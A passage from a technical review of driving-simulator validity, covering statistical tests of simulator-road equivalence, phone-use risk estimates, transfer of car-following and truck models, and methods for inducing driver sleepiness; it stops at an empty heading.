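In 1996, Blana compared studies from six simulators with a fixed base, five with a moving base and one in between to test whether more realistic simulators produce more realistic driving. At every price level, drivers' behaviour changed in the same direction as on the road, but speed, lane-keeping and mental effort still differed from real driving. The main benefits of a moving base were less sickness and better lane-keeping. Blana quotes Leonard Evans's remark that a 30-million-dollar simulator makes sense for a 150-million-dollar aircraft but is harder to justify when a real car costs about 10 thousand dollars.

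Blana compared published results from simulators that each had their own road, drivers and measures, so an excellent simulator with a badly copied road could easily look no better than a cheap one. Wynne and colleagues had more studies but faced the same problem, and they also found no straightforward relationship between fidelity and validity. *Driving simulator for evaluating the effects of road geometric design* suggests that experimental procedure may influence the results, which fits the effect of driving order in Blaauw's experiment.

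A fairer test uses the same roads in several simulators. For the Federal Highway Administration's *Making Driving Simulators More Useful for Behavioral Research* (2015), researchers recreated roundabouts in Maryland and Arizona and the entrance to a small town in Iowa. They had 167 people aged 25 to 45 drive these roads in four simulators, from the compact miniSim to the National Advanced Driving Simulator. Each person drove the route twice, once with more detailed scenery and once with less. Three of the simulators ran both with and without motion.

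Simulator motion had little effect on drivers' speed, while richer scenery lowered it by about 8 km/h in some cases, most clearly in the miniSim at the Iowa town. At the Maryland roundabout, drivers in the miniSim went almost 16 km/h faster than those in the other simulators. At low speeds, drivers in the Western Transportation Institute's simulator came closest to real speeds, while those in the largest simulator, the National Advanced Driving Simulator, drove more slowly than people on the road.

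The Federal Highway Administration concludes that simulators with high physical fidelity are likely to give good estimates of average speed, but that no single measure can represent a simulator's overall fidelity. The small effect of motion in this test is unsurprising because the roads required little hard braking or cornering, and it does not contradict the braking experiments in which stronger motion made stops smoother.

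The effect of simulator hardware depends on the task. In an experiment at the German aerospace centre DLR, the type of display changed how people drove as they approached a speed-limit sign but not a stop sign (Himmels, Fischer and colleagues, 2024, *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity*). Drivers have to read the number on a speed-limit sign, but they can recognise a stop sign by its shape and colour. A blurred display therefore distorts a study of speed limits but may not affect a study of stopping. The same presentation describes a BMW study that compared a simulator with a real car on drivers' acceptance of automated driving, and found that the results were sensitive to the quality of the motion system.

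### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Many claims of absolute validity, including the two for the Fréjus tunnel, rest on a statistical test that found no significant difference between simulator and road. In *Establishing driving simulator validity*, Himmels, Weigl and colleagues (2024) searched the literature and found that most validation studies use this reasoning. It is neither logically nor statistically correct (Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues, *Improving Inferences About Null Effects With Bayes Factors And Equivalence Tests*), because a test with too few drivers can miss a real difference. A p-value of 0.5 also does not mean that simulator and road have a 50 percent chance of being equal, because a p-value is not the probability that there is no difference (de Winter and Dodou, 2021, *Pitfalls of Statistical Methods in Traffic Psychology*).

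Suppose 16 people drive the same road in both places. For each person, the researchers subtract the road speed from the simulator speed, and these differences have a standard deviation of 8 km/h. The average difference then has a standard error of

8 / √16 = 2 km/h

and the 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.13 times as far, or 4.3 km/h, in each direction. Even if the measured average difference is exactly zero, the data are compatible with a simulator that makes people drive 4 km/h too fast or 4 km/h too slow. If the measured difference is 4 km/h, the test still finds nothing significant, and the true difference could be as large as 8 km/h. If the true difference is 4 km/h, a study of this size will miss it slightly more than half the time.

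Treating a simulator as valid when its results do not differ significantly from road data favors weak studies, because differences are harder to detect with fewer drivers and more variable driving. In the Fréjus study, truck speeds did not differ significantly at the last camera, but that camera had filmed only 13 trucks, whereas the others had filmed at least 38. The car comparison was also weak. If individual speeds had a standard deviation of 8 km/h, a comparison of 15 simulator drivers with 34 filmed cars would show a statistically significant difference only if the gap were about 5 km/h or more, and the measured gap at the last camera was 3.6 km/h.

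An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the experiment, the researchers choose a margin Δ, the largest difference that would not matter for their purpose. They then test whether the data rule out a difference as large as Δ in either direction, by calculating

t₁ = (d + Δ) / (s / √n)  t₂ = (d − Δ) / (s / √n)

where d is the average difference, s the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of drivers. With 16 drivers, they may claim equivalence if t₁ is above 1.75 and t₂ is below −1.75. For a margin of 5 km/h and a measured difference of 1 km/h, the two values are 3.0 and −2.0, so the simulator passes. For a measured difference of 3 km/h they are 4.0 and −1.0, so it does not. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

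The table shows how the two tests respond to the number of drivers, with the same standard deviation of 8 km/h.

| Drivers | Ordinary test finds a difference if the measured gap is above | Equivalence test (margin 5 km/h) passes if the measured gap is below |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.7 km/h | Cannot pass |
| 16 | 4.3 km/h | 1.5 km/h |
| 36 | 2.7 km/h | 2.7 km/h |
| 100 | 1.6 km/h | 3.7 km/h |

With 100 drivers, a measured gap of 2.5 km/h between simulator and road speeds is statistically significant but too small to matter for the chosen purpose, so the speeds also count as equivalent.

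Researchers must decide how large a difference between simulator and road results is acceptable based on how they will use the data. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car travelling at 85 km/h needs 13 percent more distance to stop than one at 80 km/h. That difference may be acceptable in a comparison of road markings but not when an engineer is setting the timing of a warning. Researchers must also set the margin before seeing the data, because afterwards they could always choose one wide enough for the simulator to pass.

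Equivalence tests also need more drivers than most simulator studies have. In the example with 16 drivers, even a perfect simulator would pass only about half the time. *Decisions About Equivalence* finds that the two one-sided tests generally need more than 250 cases per condition, even with fairly wide margins. Fewer drivers are needed when the same people drive both in the simulator and on the road, because each driver is compared with themselves.

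In the same comparison, a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a difference inside the margin than one outside it, did better with small samples. *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024) describes the dispute that followed. The Bayes factor also wrongly declared equivalence more often, and its critics showed that the methods perform about equally when they have the same error rate. The reply was that researchers do not make this adjustment in practice. No choice of statistic makes up for having too few drivers.

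These problems also affect the count of valid simulators. Some studies probably reported absolute validity because they were too small to detect a difference, and some larger studies may have rejected simulators over differences too small to matter.

### Correcting simulator values

If a simulator's errors are consistent, researchers can try to correct its data. The simplest correction subtracts a constant, such as 5 km/h. This fails if the error changes with speed, as it did in one of the four simulators in the American study, where people drove too slowly below 50 km/h and too fast above it. Subtracting a constant would improve the data above 50 km/h but worsen the data below it.

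A straight line with a slope can deal with both halves. In an invented example, drivers who average 38 km/h in the simulator average 42 on the road, and those who average 62 in the simulator average 58 on the road. The line through these points is

v_road = 16.7 + 0.67 × v_simulator

The formula works between the two measured speeds but not far outside them. For example, it predicts a road speed of 17 km/h for a car that is stationary in the simulator. Researchers at the Federal Highway Administration fitted similar models to convert speeds from their simulators, and suggest the approach could work for other simulator set-ups.

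The right slope for converting simulator speeds to road speeds also depends on whether the results will be used to predict individual drivers or to model traffic. Suppose speeds have a standard deviation of 12 km/h between drivers in the simulator and 8 km/h on the road, and each driver's two speeds have a correlation of 0.5. The best prediction for one person uses a slope of 0.5 × 8 / 12, or 0.33, so someone who drives 12 km/h above average in the simulator is predicted to drive about 4 km/h above average on the road. But applying this slope to everyone gives predicted speeds with a standard deviation of only 4 km/h, half the true figure. Reproducing the spread of real traffic requires a slope of 8 / 12, or 0.67, which makes the predictions for individuals less accurate.

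Corrections to simulator data are least reliable when researchers apply them to new drivers or new roads. Truck drivers in the Fréjus simulator drove up to 9 km/h slower than those in the real tunnel, but those in the Swedish Sim IV took bends faster than trucks in service. Catani, working at the same Turin laboratory as Lioi and colleagues, found that people drove faster in the simulator than on the real track. A correction based on that track would therefore lower the simulated truck speeds in the tunnel, which were already too low. A correction based on the tunnel would include the effect of border checks, so it would stop working if the checks ended.

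Adjusting a simulator's ordinary speeds to match those on the road does not make it predict the effect of a change correctly. In the village-entrance experiment, the redesign cut speeds about three times as much in the simulator as on the road, and no measurement from before the redesign could have revealed this difference. Similar doubts apply to simulator results on sleepy driving and on the time people need to take over from automation, which later sections cover.

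### Talking on the phone

The best-known apparent conflict between simulator and road data concerns phone conversations. In a study reported in 2006 by David Strayer's group at the University of Utah, 40 people followed a simulated car that braked from time to time. They began to brake about 70 milliseconds (9 percent) later when they were talking on the phone, whether it was handheld or hands-free. Three of them hit the car ahead while talking, and none did when they were not on the phone.

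Naturalistic studies estimate the risk of phone use from video. Analysts compare how often drivers were on the phone just before crashes and near-crashes with how often they were on it in randomly chosen clips of ordinary driving. The result is an odds ratio, in which 1 means no difference in risk. In an invented example, if drivers are on the phone in 6 percent of the clips before events and 4.8 percent of the ordinary clips, the odds ratio is about 1.3.

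In the 100-car study, the odds ratio for talking or listening on a hand-held phone was 1.29, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.80. For dialling it was about 2.8. A later study of American truck drivers found an odds ratio of about 0.4 for hands-free conversation, which would suggest that it made driving safer. Such results don't show that talking on the phone is harmless, although some people took them that way. The 100-car result for conversation was not significant, but its interval includes an 80 percent increase in the odds. A later analysis of about 900 of the more serious crashes in SHRP 2 found an odds ratio of 2.2 for hand-held conversation. It used alert, sober and undistracted driving as the baseline, which gives a higher figure than a comparison with ordinary driving would.

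Those who trust the road data argue that simulators exaggerate the danger of phone calls while driving. On the road, drivers can put off a call or end it when traffic gets difficult, but they can't when an experiment prescribes the task. Drivers usually still look at the road while talking. A conversation may also keep a tired truck driver awake or replace a more dangerous activity, such as reading a map.

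A second task may also disturb driving more in a simulator than in a real car, as two 1995 studies cited by Blana found, one by Duncan and one by Reed and Green. Duncan attributes this to drivers in the simulator already working close to their limits, while those on the track had attention to spare. A third study found the opposite for reading signs, as drivers in the simulator relaxed once they had read the sign, while those on the road did not.

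Those who trust the simulators point to gaps in the video. The 100-car study recorded about nine near-crashes for every crash, and analysts recognise many near-crashes by a late, sharp manoeuvre. A driver too absorbed in a call to notice the danger may not make such a manoeuvre, and if there is no crash, the data may not show the event at all. Cameras also miss some hands-free calls, and they cannot show how absorbing a conversation is. The effects of a task may also continue after it ends. *Texting While Driving*, a review of simulator studies, lists an experiment with 134 people in which distraction affected braking for up to 11.5 seconds. Analysts who look only at the last few seconds before a crash would miss a call that ended just before those seconds.

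In 1997 Redelmeier and Tibshirani used phone records to compare the calls that 699 Toronto drivers made shortly before a collision with their calls at the same time on earlier days. They estimated that phoning made a collision about four times as likely. Critics replied that some of these people were not driving during the earlier periods used for comparison, which would inflate the estimate.

The simulator and road results can both be right, because they measure different things. The relative risk of phoning while driving is

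relative risk = E × F

where E is how often drivers meet a hazard while phoning, relative to other driving, and F is how likely they are to crash when they meet one, again relative to other driving. A simulator experiment gives everyone the same hazards, so it fixes E at 1 and measures something close to F. A naturalistic study measures the product of the two. If talking made a crash 80 percent more likely at each hazard, but drivers phoned in places where hazards were 30 percent rarer, the relative risk would be 1.8 × 0.7, or about 1.3, which is what the 100-car study found. These two percentages are only an illustration, since nobody has measured E and F separately for the same drivers.

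F is the relevant number for a warning system that must reach a driver during a call, because the hazard is already there. To predict how many crashes a ban on phoning would prevent, an analyst also needs to know E and what drivers would do instead of talking.

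## Models of following, braking and stopping

Comparing one measure at a time, such as average speed, shows where simulator data differ from real driving. A driver-behaviour model combines several measures in one formula, so their errors can add up or partly cancel. To find out which, researchers fit the same formula to simulator data and to field data and compare the results. They have done this in most detail for car-following.

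### A formula for following a car

The model that Paschalidis and colleagues tested is descended from a General Motors model of 1961. It treats the difference in speed between two cars as a stimulus, and the follower's acceleration as a response that weakens with distance:

a(t) = α · |ΔV(t − τ)|^λ / ΔT(t)^γ + ε

Here ΔV is the speed of the car ahead minus the follower's, τ the follower's reaction time and ΔT the time headway. The constant α sets the general strength of the response, λ and γ set how it changes with speed difference and headway, and ε is random scatter. Drivers brake to avoid a collision but speed up only to keep pace, so the model has separate sets of values for when the car ahead is slower and when it is faster.

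With the values from the Leeds simulator, a driver who is 1.5 seconds behind another car and closing at 2 m/s brakes at

0.255 × 2^0.704 / 1.5^0.480 = 0.34 m/s²

which is very gentle. Reaction time differs between people, so the model assumes that each driver's value comes from a skewed distribution between 0 and 4 seconds, and estimates the centre and width of that distribution. This brings the number of parameters to ten. The fitting procedure, called maximum likelihood, picks the ten values that make the recorded accelerations most probable.

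### One simulator and two motorways

Paschalidis and colleagues fitted this model to three datasets: the 36 simulator drivers, traffic on Interstate 80 (I-80) in California, and traffic on the M1 motorway near Leeds. They took one sample per second and dropped samples with headways above 4 seconds, because a driver that far back is no longer really following. The last four rows of the table are calculated from their fitted values.

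| | Leeds simulator | I-80 | M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 36 | 469 | 619 |
| Samples | 7,191 | 14,826 | 3,302 |
| Average speed | 53 km/h | 30 km/h | 94 km/h |
| Median reaction time | 1.9 s | 0.7 s | 1.7 s |
| Braking, 1.5 s behind and closing at 2 m/s | 0.34 m/s² | 0.90 m/s² | 1.19 m/s² |
| Speeding up, 1.5 s behind a car pulling away at 2 m/s | 0.50 m/s² | 1.12 m/s² | 0.59 m/s² |
| Scatter while speeding up | 0.34 m/s² | 0.73 m/s² | 0.70 m/s² |

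Drivers in the simulator braked much more gently than those on either motorway at the same speed difference and headway. Paschalidis and colleagues suggest that simulator drivers may judge risk differently because they cannot be hurt. But the hardest deceleration in the three data sets, about 10 m/s², came from the simulator. Both results fit other simulator studies, which found that drivers brake late and hard, since a driver who responds weakly at first may have to brake sharply afterwards.

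The M1 braking figure is probably too high. Most accelerations in that data set were negative, so the researchers sorted the samples by whether the driver was slowing down. For the other two data sets, they sorted by whether the car ahead was slower. The M1 braking group leaves out drivers who were closing on the car ahead but did not brake, which makes the average response look stronger.

Reaction times in the simulator did not differ consistently from those on real roads. The simulator drivers took almost three times as long to react as those on I-80, but their typical reaction time did not differ significantly from that on the M1. Congestion may explain the short times on I-80, because drivers in a slow, dense queue have good reason to watch the car ahead closely. The M1 estimate is uncertain, because a delay of up to 4 seconds is hard to detect in about 5 seconds of film per driver.

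### Testing the parameters and the whole model

The researchers compared the models in two ways. The first takes one parameter at a time and divides the gap between the two estimates by its standard error. The constant for speeding up was 0.3506 in the simulator and 0.8304 on I-80, with standard errors of 0.050 and 0.060:

t = (0.3506 − 0.8304) / √(0.050² + 0.060²) = −6.1

A t-value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant. For I-80, eight of the ten parameters differed significantly from the simulator's. For the M1, three did: the scatter while speeding up, the braking constant and the exponent for speed difference in braking. The researchers write that all four braking parameters differ, but only two have significant t-values. The M1 matched the simulator better partly because its estimates were imprecise. Two of the M1 values for speeding up were so uncertain that they did not differ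 significantly from zero, and a test is unlikely to find a significant difference between such uncertain values and the simulator's.

The second comparison, the transferability test statistic, takes the whole model and asks how much worse the simulator's parameters explain the field data than the field's own parameters do:

TTS = −2 [LL(simulator parameters) − LL(field parameters)]

LL is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the recorded accelerations. If the two models were equivalent, the statistic would stay below 18.31 in 95 percent of cases. It was 19,771 for I-80 and 6,522 for the M1, so the simulator model failed the test on both roads.

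The M1 statistic is smaller only because it is summed over fewer samples. Per sample, it is 1.3 for I-80 and 2.0 for the M1. This means the simulator's parameters gave a typical acceleration on I-80 about half the probability that the road's own parameters gave it, and on the M1 a little over a third. Overall, the simulator model fits the M1 worse than I-80, although more of its individual parameters match those for the M1.

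On I-80, the simulator model fails mostly because it underestimates how much accelerations vary. It puts them within about 0.34 m/s² of its prediction, but real ones vary by more than twice as much, so it gives many ordinary accelerations a probability near zero. If half of the I-80 samples fall in the part of the model for speeding up, this alone accounts for about four fifths of the shortfall. Some of the extra variation is probably measurement error, because the road accelerations come from film and the simulator's are exact. Traffic simulated with the Leeds values would be too smooth, and its drivers would also respond too weakly.

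### What else differed

A failed test shows that two data sets differ without showing why. Besides the simulator itself, Paschalidis and colleagues list many possible causes:

| | Leeds simulator | I-80 | M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Britain | United States | Britain |
| Road | 3 lanes | 5 lanes and a car-pool lane | 3 main lanes and 2 joining or leaving |
| Traffic | Slow, programmed | Congested | Fast, with many lane changes |
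| Vehicles | One model of car | Many | Many |
| Year of recording | – | 2005 | 2013 |

The speed difference between a driver and the car ahead varied more in the simulator, with a spread of 6.1 m/s, than on I-80 (1.2 m/s) or the M1 (2.9 m/s). Much of the simulator model is therefore based on large speed differences that hardly ever occurred on I-80, and the formula may have a different shape when the speed difference is large.

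Applying the same t-test to the published estimates for the two real roads shows that seven of the ten parameters differ between I-80 and the M1, almost as many as between I-80 and the simulator. Moving the Californian model to Yorkshire would therefore also fail. The Leeds test shows that the simulator's values are unsafe to use directly, but it cannot show how much of the error comes from the simulator. Measuring that would take a virtual copy of one of these roads, with similar traffic and drivers.

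### The simpler model that passed

*Transferability of Car-Following Models Between Driving Simulator and Field Traffic* (Papadimitriou and Choudhury, 2017), an earlier Leeds study, had a more encouraging result. It used a different simulator experiment with 40 drivers, film from the same two motorways, and a similar formula with a fixed reaction time of 0.5 seconds for everybody. Six of the eight parameters differed from those on the M1, and seven from those on I-80, but the model as a whole passed the transferability test on both roads, with statistics of 2.78 and 2.11 against a limit of 5.99. Papadimitriou and Choudhury concluded that simulator data are suitable for building the driver models in traffic-simulation software, but not for studying the effect of a single variable.

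Paschalidis and colleagues believe that the difference lies in the reaction times, and that letting these vary between drivers widens the gap between simulator and road. The figures in the 2017 study suggest instead that some of them are wrong. The scatter while speeding up was 0.152 m/s² in the simulator and 0.024 m/s² on the M1. A model that assumes six times too much scatter loses more than one unit of log-likelihood for every sample taken while speeding up. Over thousands of samples the loss should be large, but the reported loss for the entire M1 data set was 1.4 units.

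The formulas also give very different results. For a driver 3 seconds behind another car and closing at 2 m/s, the simulator model predicts braking of 0.26 m/s². The formula printed for I-80 raises the speed difference to the power 11 and predicts about 1,600 m/s², more than 160 times the acceleration of gravity, so the two models cannot be interchangeable. A match was unlikely in any case, because the average speed was 107 km/h in the simulator and 18 km/h on I-80. The test also used the limit for two parameters (5.99) instead of the limit for eight (15.5), but the model would have passed either way. The 2017 result is therefore weak evidence that a simulator model can work on the road unchanged.

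### Repairing the simulator model with road data

If some road data are available, analysts can use them to correct the simulator's parameters. Bayesian updating, the simplest method, averages the two estimates and gives each a weight of one divided by its variance, the square of its standard error:

β = (β_s / σ_s² + β_r / σ_r²) / (1 / σ_s² + 1 / σ_r²)

where s stands for simulator and r for road. For the constant for speeding up, the simulator variance is 0.0025 and the I-80 variance 0.0036. The simulator gets 59 percent of the weight, and the result is 0.548.

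This value describes neither place. The method assumes that both estimates measure the same true number and differ only by chance, so it gives the simulator's estimate more weight for being precise, even though that estimate is wrong for I-80. The updated model failed the transferability test again, with values of 1,286 for I-80 and 1,399 for the M1.

Combined transfer estimation corrects for this by adding the squared gap between the two estimates to the simulator's variance:

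σ_s² → σ_s² + (β_s − β_r)²

The gap is 0.48 and its square is 0.23, so the simulator's variance becomes about 90 times larger. The simulator's weight falls to 1.5 percent, and the result is 0.823.

Paschalidis and colleagues report 0.838, which cannot be right because a weighted average with positive weights must lie between its two inputs, and 0.838 is above both. Their formula adds the term (β_s − β_r)(β_r − β_s), which is negative whenever the two values differ, and using it gives exactly 0.838. The method minimises mean square error, which is variance plus squared bias, so the added term should be the square of the gap and cannot be negative. The error probably comes from notation. When all the parameters are corrected together, the term is a column vector of gaps multiplied by its transpose, which is commonly marked with a prime. Reading the prime as a reversal of the subtraction gives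 the wrong sign.

The slip makes little difference for I-80 but a larger one for the M1, as the same constant shows:

| Constant for speeding up | I-80 | M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator estimate | 0.351 | 0.351 |
| Road estimate | 0.830 | 0.428 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.548 | 0.368 |
| Combined transfer, printed value | 0.838 | 0.299 |
| Combined transfer, squared gap added | 0.823 | 0.389 |
| Simulator's weight in the last line | 1.5% | 50% |

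The printed M1 value lies below both inputs. For the headway exponent, it is negative (−0.079), which would mean that drivers accelerate harder the farther they are behind. With the correct sign, it would be about 0.05.

Paschalidis and colleagues report that the model passes after combined transfer estimation, with a statistic of 9.16 on both roads. It is odd that such different data gave the same value to two decimals. Even a correct pass would prove little. For I-80, the road estimate makes up 98.5 percent of the "transferred" constant, and the test then compares the model with the same road data that produced that estimate. The simulator contributed almost nothing, and an analyst who already has 14,826 samples from I-80 can use the I-80 model.

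Updating would be more useful where road data are scarce. If the I-80 film had yielded a hundredth of the samples but the same estimate, the estimate's standard error would be ten times larger, the simulator's weight would rise to 61 percent, and the combined estimate would be 0.54. However, the gap of 0.48 would then be smaller than its standard error of about 0.6, so the analyst would be correcting for a bias that the data could not distinguish from chance.

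A short calculation shows that averaging the two estimates by Bayesian updating gives a smaller expected error than the road data alone only if the true gap between them is smaller than the standard error of their difference, or roughly if the t-value is between −1 and 1. The constant for speeding up meets this condition on the M1, where t is −0.7, but is far from meeting it on I-80. Ben-Akiva, Bulduc and Pene (1995), in *The Combined Estimator Approach to Model Transferability and Updating*, likewise find that the combined estimate is more accurate when the bias is fairly small, and offer a test of whether to combine.

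Results from other studies are mixed. Paschalidis and colleagues cite studies in which combined transfer estimation did better than Bayesian updating. In *Updating function model*, Sanko deals with a similar problem, where one data set is large but old and the other is small but recent. Sanko reports that in an earlier study both methods did worse than a model built from the recent data alone.

### Fitting both data sets at once

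Joint estimation keeps more of the information in the simulator data. Paschalidis and colleagues fitted one model to the simulator and road data together, with common exponents and six scale factors that let the simulator's responses, scatter and reaction times differ from the road's. A factor of 1 would mean no difference. The factor for braking was 0.31 with I-80 and 0.49 with the M1, which confirms that simulator drivers braked at a third to a half of the real strength. The factor for speeding up was 0.54 with I-80 and 0.86 with the M1, the latter not significantly different from 1.

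The scale factors improved the fit greatly, but the joint model was still significantly worse than two separate models, with test statistics of 82 for I-80 and 56 for the M1 against a critical value of 9.5. Paschalidis and colleagues conclude that joint estimation did not capture the differences well enough. That seems too harsh, because the loss in the I-80 version is only about 0.002 units of log-likelihood per sample, compared with 0.67 for the uncorrected simulator model. With roughly 22,000 samples, the test will detect differences too small to matter, especially when samples from one driver resemble each other.

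Joint estimation could also use simulator data to estimate what roadside film can't show, such as the effect of tiredness, and road data to set the overall strength of braking. This works only if tiredness changes braking in the same proportion in the simulator and on the road, which researchers cannot confirm from film without information about the drivers.

### Stopping at a yellow light

When a traffic light turns yellow, an approaching driver has to decide whether to stop or go. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1 second to react and brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² needs 46 metres to stop. If the yellow lasts 3 seconds, the car covers 42 metres in that time, so it can clear a junction 10 metres wide only if it is within 32 metres of the stop line when the yellow starts. Between 32 and 46 metres, the driver can neither stop comfortably nor clear the junction in time. Traffic engineers call this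 range the dilemma zone.

*VISTA-DZ* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to predict whether a driver will stop or go when a traffic light changes. Its inputs are the car's distance, speed and acceleration in the three seconds before the change, and a profile of the driver. For simulator drivers, a vision-language model describes the driver's style from plots of earlier approaches, and a second model converts the description into 384 numbers. The simulator data contain 961 approaches by 20 people using a desk set-up with a gaming wheel, and the field data contain 172 approaches by six people in a real car.

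The researchers tried three ways of predicting the real drivers' decisions. In the first, zero-shot transfer, they trained the network on simulator data alone. In the other two, they left out one real driver at a time and trained on the remaining five, with or without the simulator data.

| Training data | Reported accuracy | Correct out of 172 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only (zero-shot) | 84.9% | 146 |
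| Five real drivers | 86.3% | 146 |
| Simulator and five real drivers | 89.4% | 154 |

The reported percentages are not quite comparable, because the first weights all approaches equally, while the other two are averages over six drivers, one of whom made only nine approaches. Counted by approach, the network trained only on simulator data did exactly as well as the one trained on data from the five real drivers, which is a good result.

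Adding the simulator data to the real data gave eight more correct predictions, but five of the eight came from one driver, who made 64 of the 172 approaches. Accuracy rose for four drivers, fell for one and stayed the same for one. The average gain per driver was 3.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2 to +8. These results show that transfer is possible and that adding the simulator data probably did not reduce accuracy, but six drivers are too few to show that combining the data is better or to predict how accurate the network would be for other drivers. Even within the simulator, accuracy for a left-out driver ranged from 66 to 100 percent.

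A second experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the zero-shot figure. Wei and colleagues compared five versions of the network, this time training on about four fifths of the simulator data and keeping the rest for testing. They then tested each version on the same 172 real approaches:

| Version of the network | Accuracy in the simulator | Accuracy in the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Small, no driver profile | 84.5% | 78.5% |
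| Large, no driver profile | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| Small, with profile | 86.0% | 78.5% |
| Small, with profile and attention to key moments | 88.6% | 76.7% |
| Full version | 90.2% | 70.9% |

The full version was the best in the simulator and the worst in the real car. The same network scored 84.9 percent when trained on all the simulator data. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger training set, and add that a flexible network can learn patterns peculiar to the simulator. But the training set was only a quarter larger, a modest change for a jump of 14 points. The researchers used a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, so nobody can tell how much of the jump is luck. Someone with only simulator data would have picked the full version and might have got either result.

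The real drivers' profiles are another weakness. Wei and colleagues built them by filling a text template with statistics from each person's recorded approaches, including how often the person drove on. The profile of a driver who nearly always drives on therefore reveals most of the decisions to be predicted. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a profile of any new driver. A car could build one over weeks of driving, but it would have to predict each decision from earlier ones only.

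The field test also resembled the simulator more than ordinary driving would. The approaches took place on a dead-end road in Riverside, California, with a traffic light inside the car that an experimenter switched by hand. Drivers did not risk a side collision by going or a rear-end collision by stopping. The network coped with a real car's movements and sensors, which is a useful step, but the study did not test decisions at a junction with traffic.

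### Truck drivers in bends and on hills

The truck driver model of Romano and colleagues has two parts. One chooses a target speed based on features of the road ahead, such as bends and speed limits, and the other works the pedals to hold that speed. Engineers want such a model so they can calculate how much energy trucks would use on routes that nobody has driven yet. The data for both parts came from the Sim IV experiment, and the logs from trucks in service were used to check the speeds in bends.

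The exponent for slowing down in bends, fitted separately to each source, was half as large in the simulator (0.23) as on the road (0.46). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the simulator's confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 0.28, while the exponents of the 25 individual trucks ranged from 0.37 to 0.48. Poor speed perception in the simulator may explain it. Another possible reason is that the simulator had only three radii, from 125 to 250 metres, while the road data covered 20 to 500 metres. The simulated road's 70 km/h limit may also have held back the faster drivers in the widest bend, which would flatten the fitted curve.

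The variation between drivers did not carry over either:

| Variation in speed for a given radius | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Between drivers (on the road, between trucks) | 16% | 5.6% |
| Left unexplained | 4.8% | 17.7% |

In the simulator, drivers differed greatly from one another but each was consistent. On the road, trucks differed little on average, but each truck's speed varied a lot from bend to bend because of traffic, visibility, the road surface and other factors the formula omits. Several people may also share a truck, which would hide some differences between them. A fleet simulated with the Sim IV values would consist of very fast and very slow drivers whose speeds hardly vary from bend to bend.

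The pedal part of the model has not been tested on real roads. Romano and colleagues estimated it from drives over slopes of 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 percent, assuming that drivers try to hold a steady speed. The model calculates how far to press the pedal from the current speed error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The estimates varied widely between drivers and slopes. Downhill they were mostly plausible, but uphill many reached the limits that the researchers had set, probably because engine power and gear changes affect a loaded truck's speed on a climb more than the driver does.

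The researchers also tried a version in which the driver leaves the pedal alone until the speed has drifted far enough to notice. People may well drive like this, but they would probably let the speed drift further in a simulator, where it is harder to judge, than on a road. The threshold should therefore be estimated from the road logs.

### Classifying risky driving

Some studies collect both simulator and road data but don't test a model trained on one against the other. Garefalakis, Michelaraki and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting risky driving behavior with classification algorithms*, recorded 36 Belgian drivers in a simulator. They also ran a separate naturalistic driving study, which covered more than 7,000 trips, with 39 to 51 drivers in each of four phases. They defined three levels of risk by time headway: normal at 2 seconds or more, dangerous from 1.4 to 2 seconds, and "avoidable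 accident" below that. They trained four kinds of classifier to predict the level from speed, speed limit and distance travelled.

The best program reached 84 percent accuracy on the simulator data, and the best on the road data reached 77 percent. Each program was tested on data from the same source it was trained on, so these figures don't measure how well a simulator-trained program would work on the road. The difference between them also may not mean that simulator driving is easier to classify, because the two data sets contain different people, roads and mixtures of safe and risky driving.

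Both figures are probably too high for drivers outside the data. The researchers split the data at random rather than by driver or trip, and a program can easily use the distance travelled to match neighbouring moments of the same journey. In the simulator, distance also gives the position on a fixed route, so a program could learn where people tend to follow closely. Accuracy also overstates how well a program performs when most driving is normal. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 63 percent for the best simulator program and 60 percent for the best road program.

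The prediction's practical value is also unclear, since the cars in the road study had a camera system that measures headway directly. But the two data sets use the same three inputs and the same definition of risk, so a model could be trained on one and tested on the other without new recordings. This would show whether the predictions hold across the two data sets, which the separate results do not establish.

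## Sleepiness detectors built on simulator data

Sleepiness detectors depend on simulators even more than car-following models do. According to the 2012 review *Detecting Driver Drowsiness Based on Sensors*, it is dangerous to send people who can hardly stay awake onto public roads, and asking them how sleepy they feel distracts them from driving.

Ordinary field data are rarely enough to check whether sleepiness detectors built on simulator data work on real roads. In SAFER's Swedish project *Sleep EYE II*, researchers planned to take sleepiness thresholds from a simulator and apply them to recordings from euroFOT, a large European trial of assistance systems. But Fors, Hallvig and colleagues (2013) found it very hard to establish sleepiness in such recordings. Nobody had noted how long the drivers had slept or been awake, and the video was too poor for observers to judge how sleepy they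 were.

### Making people sleepy

Simulator studies usually make drivers sleepy by combining lost sleep, late hours and boredom. In *Characterisation of Drowsy Driver Behaviour and Drowsiness Baseline Data Set*, Periago, Jackson and colleagues had 10 people stay awake for 24 hours without coffee. Each then drove for up to 90 minutes between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., in dim light, around a 20-kilometre motorway loop with no other traffic. The researchers had to set the speed to 110 km/h to make it feel like 80.

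The Iowa researchers used a milder way to make drivers sleepy in *The detection of drowsiness using a driver monitoring system*. Their drivers got up by 7 a.m., took no naps and drove from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m., because the team wanted to detect sleepiness before long eye closures made it obvious. Sometimes a simulator drive is enough to make people drowsy. In *Prediction of drowsiness using EEG signals in young Indonesian drivers*, people became drowsier during a daytime drive without having lost any sleep.

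Other recordings contain acted sleepiness. *Real-Time Drivers' Drowsiness Detection and Analysis through Deep Learning* (2025) uses a video collection from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, for which 36 people played a simple driving game and acted out yawning, slow blinking and falling asleep on instruction. A detector trained on these images learns how people look when they act sleepy.

### Measuring sleepiness

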